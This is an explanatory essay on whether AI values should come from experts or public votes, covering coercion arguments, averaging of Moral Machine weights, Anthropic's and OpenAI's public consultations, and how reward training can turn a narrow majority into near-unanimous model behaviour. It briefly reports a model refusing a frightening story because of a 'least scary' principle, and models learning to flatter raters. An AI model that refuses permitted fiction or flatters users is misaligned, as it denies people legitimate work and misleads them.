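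Others object to rule by experts whatever its results, because it gives some people illegitimate power over the rest. That power could be authority, or it could be coercion, which restricts people's freedom to do as they want. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing worry. An assistant that refuses to buy meat restricts its user without commanding them to be a vegetarian. In the health service case, a doctor who thinks the ban is wrong can defy it and risk dismissal, but a patient whose assistant won't make the booking has no order to defy. Whether the service may restrict her in this way therefore matters much more in her case than whether she has a duty to comply.

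Supporters who justify public input as a protection against coercion must show that an AI's constraints can coerce people, that the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not solve the problem as well. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four claims.

Whether a constraint coerces anyone depends on the alternatives. A supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce customers who can shop elsewhere. If the patient can easily use another assistant or phone the foreign clinic herself, the constraint is a nuisance at most. But if the service's assistant is the only way to get her medical records, and the clinic won't accept her without them, the constraint is much more like coercion. The people who chose it would be coercing her through the assistant.

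The claim that such coercion is unjustified relies on the moral premise that coercion is wrong unless somebody can justify it, and people who stress their moral uncertainty need to explain why they are sure of that. They can reasonably answer that they are more certain of some moral claims than of others. A harder objection is that experts might have a method for acting under uncertainty. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend one that weights each moral view by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. Suppose an expert thinks it 52% likely that arranging the death is wrong and 48% likely that refusing is wrong. If a wrongful refusal would be 10% worse than a wrongful arrangement, the method favours helping, since 0.48 × 1.1 is slightly more than 0.52. But the 1,000 would disagree about both the probabilities and the stakes, so they would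 still be divided over the expert's estimates.

The democratic procedure needs a justification too. Any vote rests on assumptions about who may take part and how much each vote counts, and some of the people affected may reject them. Another vote cannot settle that disagreement without making the same assumptions. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. Leaving the decision to experts raises the same problem, since somebody has to choose the experts. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with deep moral disagreements will agree on too little to govern how an AI behaves. Adding rules that some people reject brings back the coercion that the procedure was supposed to justify. A rule that passes by 520 to 480 is a very clear case, because it overrides the 480 people who voted against it.

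Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone. They suggest combining the two while preventing any one AI, or any one set of values, from becoming unavoidable. They also point out that training a model on people's ratings is a way of *implementing* values, and that the ratings can come from a few experts or from the public, so a company that collects millions of ratings has not necessarily let the public decide.

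### How averaging treats a minority

In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged imaginary accidents in which a self-driving car had to harm one group or another. Other researchers then proposed inferring how much weight each person gives to considerations such as the number of lives saved, and averaging everyone's weights to set the car's policy. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how this averaging would affect a minority.

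Their model has a majority, A, and a minority, D, which makes up a share α of the population. Everyone in a group has the same list of weights, θ. A person scores an outcome by multiplying each of its features by her weight for that feature and adding up the results, and she prefers the outcome with the higher score. The car uses the average weights:

θ_C = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_D

Each list of weights points in some direction, like an arrow, and only the direction affects which outcome wins. Feffer and colleagues assume that all arrows have the same length and that the cases the car meets are spread evenly in all directions. If everyone reports her weights honestly, the minority then gets its way in this share of the cases on which the groups disagree:

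(angle between θ_C and θ_A) ÷ (angle between θ_D and θ_A)

The table applies this formula to minorities of different sizes.

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins if the groups disagree on half of all cases | Disputes it wins if they disagree on five-sixths |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 47% | 44% |
| 40% | 37% | 26% |
| 30% | 26% | 13% |
| 10% | 7% | 2% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worse the more the groups disagree. Still, averaging treats it far better than a separate majority vote on each case, which a united minority would lose every time. Under averaging, a minority of 48% wins close to its proportional share.

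This depends on both groups reporting their weights honestly. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own in the opposite direction so that the average matches what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that if there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. A stable outcome exists only if the angle between the groups' true weights is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. For groups of 52% and 48%, that means disagreeing on fewer than about 63% of cases.

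Real groups are less uniform than this, and few people answering questions about imaginary accidents will know enough about everyone else's answers to exaggerate so precisely. The danger is greater when organised campaigns know that their answers will become policy.

Taking the median weight for each consideration would remove an individual's incentive to lie, but the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person, as in lottery voting, encourages honesty and gives the minority its proportional share on average. The timing of the draw matters a great deal for an AI. A new draw for each case would let a 48% minority decide about 48% of disputes, whereas a single draw before training would put one person's morality into every car.

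Later researchers working on "pluralistic alignment" try to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe three versions, taken from Taylor Sorensen and colleagues. A model can present the range of reasonable views, give different answers in proportion to how many people hold them, or let each user steer it towards a particular outlook. For the health service's assistant, presenting both views works well when a patient asks whether assisted dying is wrong. It doesn't help when she asks for a booking, because the assistant either makes it or doesn't. Answering in proportion would mean refusing 52% of patients at random, which few people on either side would defend.

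### What two consultations did with disagreement

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into AI, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and statements they judged hateful, irrelevant or unworkable, which left 275.

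The researchers ranked these statements by a score called group-aware or group-informed consensus. Software first sorted participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group.

| Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Average, if the groups are equal in size | Score |
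|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 52% | 0.13 |
| 55% | 49% | 52% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 72% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The statements in the first two rows have the same narrow majority, but the score is twice as high when the support comes from both groups. Huang and colleagues present this scoring as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they expected training to work better with a document of similar length. The cutoff score of 0.723 followed from this target and was not chosen directly. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the public one would have included more divisive statements.

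No statement with 52% support could have met this cutoff. A statement's score can't be higher than the level of agreement in the less favourable group, so it needed at least 72% agreement in each group. In effect, this was a supermajority rule that gave each opinion group a veto. Choosing "pass" counted the same as disagreeing, so a group could block a statement largely by being unsure about it.

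The protection also depends on how the software divides people into groups. Three groups with 90% agreement in each give a score of 0.73, which is high enough, but adding a fourth such group lowers the score to 0.66, which is too low. A minority too small to form its own group gets little protection. If thirty people in an opinion group of 500 all rejected a statement, they would lower that group's agreement by at most six percentage points.

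Two of the statements that failed for lack of consensus across the groups contradicted each other. One would have put the common good above individual rights, and the other would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both, among 21 examples they supplied to start the process. Users will still ask questions on which the two values conflict, and the model will still produce some answer, so leaving both statements out was not neutral. The researchers acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, so the default was whatever its other principles and earlier training produced.

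The statements that passed could also be contentious in practice. One became an instruction to prefer the "least scary" response, and the resulting model refused a user's request for a frightening story about death. Some participants who agreed with the statement were probably thinking of threats rather than fiction. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation on most statements and took this as a sign of common ground. That reading is fair for broad aims, but they also note that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

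Two years later, OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each prompt. OpenAI had chosen prompts whose best answer might be a matter of opinion. It then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

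An average agreement of 80% can include very close splits. If agreement were 83% on nine prompts and 53% on a tenth, the average would be 80%. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone on questions that divided participants, and left those questions for future research. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared, turned some of them into proposed changes, and had its staff review the proposals. The reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality.

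| | Collective constitution, 2023 | Collective alignment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | The organisers wrote the first 21 statements and participants added the rest, subject to moderation | OpenAI |
| Support needed for a rule | A score of about 0.72, set by the length of Anthropic's constitution | No fixed share; OpenAI's reviewers decided |
| What happened without enough support | No rule on the subject, so the model's other training decided | The existing Model Spec stood |
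| What the results changed | An experimental model | The document that guides OpenAI's models |

The public had more control over the 2023 constitution, but that constitution shaped only an experimental model. The 2025 consultation could affect what OpenAI's users experience, but no majority of participants, however large, could force a change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Neither project let a narrow majority write a rule, so neither tests whether people would accept a rule made that way.

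*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the 2023 project, is unusually open about how many decisions the organisers made. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself. The team also merged similar statements but was unsure this was the right choice, since keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better.

### How training can erase a margin

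Once people have expressed their preferences, engineers still have to train a model on them. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers use the comparisons to give each answer a numerical reward. They often rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

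1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 52% of people prefer A, the reward difference that fits their choices is ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. If 90% prefer A, the difference is about 2.2. At this stage, the size of the difference still reflects how narrow the majority was.

The engineers then train the model to give answers with high rewards. To stop it from changing too drastically, they subtract a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's new probabilities of giving each answer with the old ones. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best balance between reward and penalty is

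new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the model was originally equally likely to give either answer, and β is 0.02. The exponent for a 52–48 preference is then 0.08/0.02 = 4, so the odds of A become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other preferences and penalties. Its figures are illustrative and don't describe any company's system.

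| People who prefer A | How often the model gives A if β = 1 | If β = 0.1 | If β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 90% | 90% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

With a weak penalty, a majority of 52% has almost the same effect as a majority of 90%. Users could not tell from the model's answers that nearly half of the people consulted had preferred B. The majority might also be a sampling accident. If the public were evenly divided, a random sample of 1,000 people would still favour one answer by at least 520 to 480 about 22% of the time, and training would then make the model give that answer almost every time.

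The result also depends on how often the model gave answer A before training. If it did so only 10% of the time, the same training would raise this to about 86%. Real training also differs from this calculation, because engineers fit rewards to many questions together and often stop before reaching the theoretical optimum.

An election also ignores the size of the majority, but when 1,000 people vote on a ban, they know that the winner will take everything. In training, a narrow majority can take everything as a side effect of a penalty that engineers chose to keep the model stable. Engineers could often avoid this, since a model that discusses a moral question can describe both views.

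In the 2023 constitution, a statement that barely passed the cutoff became a principle with the same weight as one that almost everyone supported. The researchers had considered using the scores as weights but did not. During training, technical settings also had large effects, including behaviour that no participant had voted for. Anthropic reports that an early version answered the greeting "hey" by apologising for harmful things it had supposedly said before, because the training data put too much emphasis on avoiding harm.

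### One rule for all or choice within limits

Companies can avoid some of these votes by letting users decide. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to letting users customise its models, while keeping guardrails against real harm. In its work on collective alignment, the company also raised the possibility of several defaults that reflect different values.

Letting users choose their own settings is clearly better than a single rule when a choice affects only the person who makes it. If 520 people want the health service's assistant to be formal and 480 want it to be chatty, separate settings can satisfy all 1,000, whereas a vote would needlessly disappoint 480. Booking assisted deaths is different, because many of the 520 who oppose it object to what the assistant would help *other* patients to do. Letting each patient choose would give the other 480 what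 they want, as it would with the ban itself. The case against individual choice is even clearer for self-driving cars, because almost nobody thinks that passengers should be free to choose a setting that sacrifices pedestrians.

Competition between AI companies can let users avoid one assistant's moral rules by switching to a differently aligned assistant. Steingrüber and Baum are right that a patient who can switch is not under much coercion from the first assistant. But if switching is easy, the rules won't protect a frail patient either, because her relatives can switch too. A rule meant to protect third parties works only if people can't avoid it, and then its supporters must justify the coercion.

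Someone must also set the limits within which users choose. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which users cannot override. It has good reasons, since some of those rules concern dangers that ordinary users can't see in a single conversation. But the public then has the least influence over the rules that nobody can opt out of, where the case for public input is strongest.

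### Objections to taking values from votes

Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should not align AI with people's combined preferences at all. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but when they rate answers, they tend to reward agreement more than correction, so models learn to flatter them. Kazeev and Phan therefore want developers to train models to be competent within fixed requirements of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow for different values only where these requirements permit it.

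The argument is persuasive about facts. If 900 of the 1,000 voted for the assistant to tell patients that assisted deaths are always painful, the majority would not make the claim true, and the assistant should not say it. But both sides in the vote on bookings can accept accuracy and honesty, so those standards don't settle it. Lawfulness settles it only if the law already forbids such help, and then the dispute is about the law. Kazeev and Phan leave open a wide range of legitimate trade-offs between values, and the vote seems to fall within it. They limit what a majority may decide but don't explain how to decide the rest.

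Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, object to treating the output of systems like Polis as a decision. In their view, no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to measure it. For example, such systems assume that a statement represents the public if people who otherwise disagree endorse it, which is reasonable but is still an assumption someone had to choose. A 52–48 split illustrates their point, because the same opinions would produce a rule under simple majority voting, no rule under the consensus score, and a compromise under averaging. They recommend using the results as a compass to help people understand one another and find common ground, and they warn against treating them as binding.

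When a vote is only advisory, someone else still makes the decision. If the managers of the health service received a 520–480 result as advice, they could investigate why people disagreed and look for a rule that more of them could accept, but they could also ignore the result. The 1,000 voters might have ways to hold the managers to account, such as demanding a binding vote. Users of a commercial AI model can complain or switch to a competitor, but they cannot vote its managers out.
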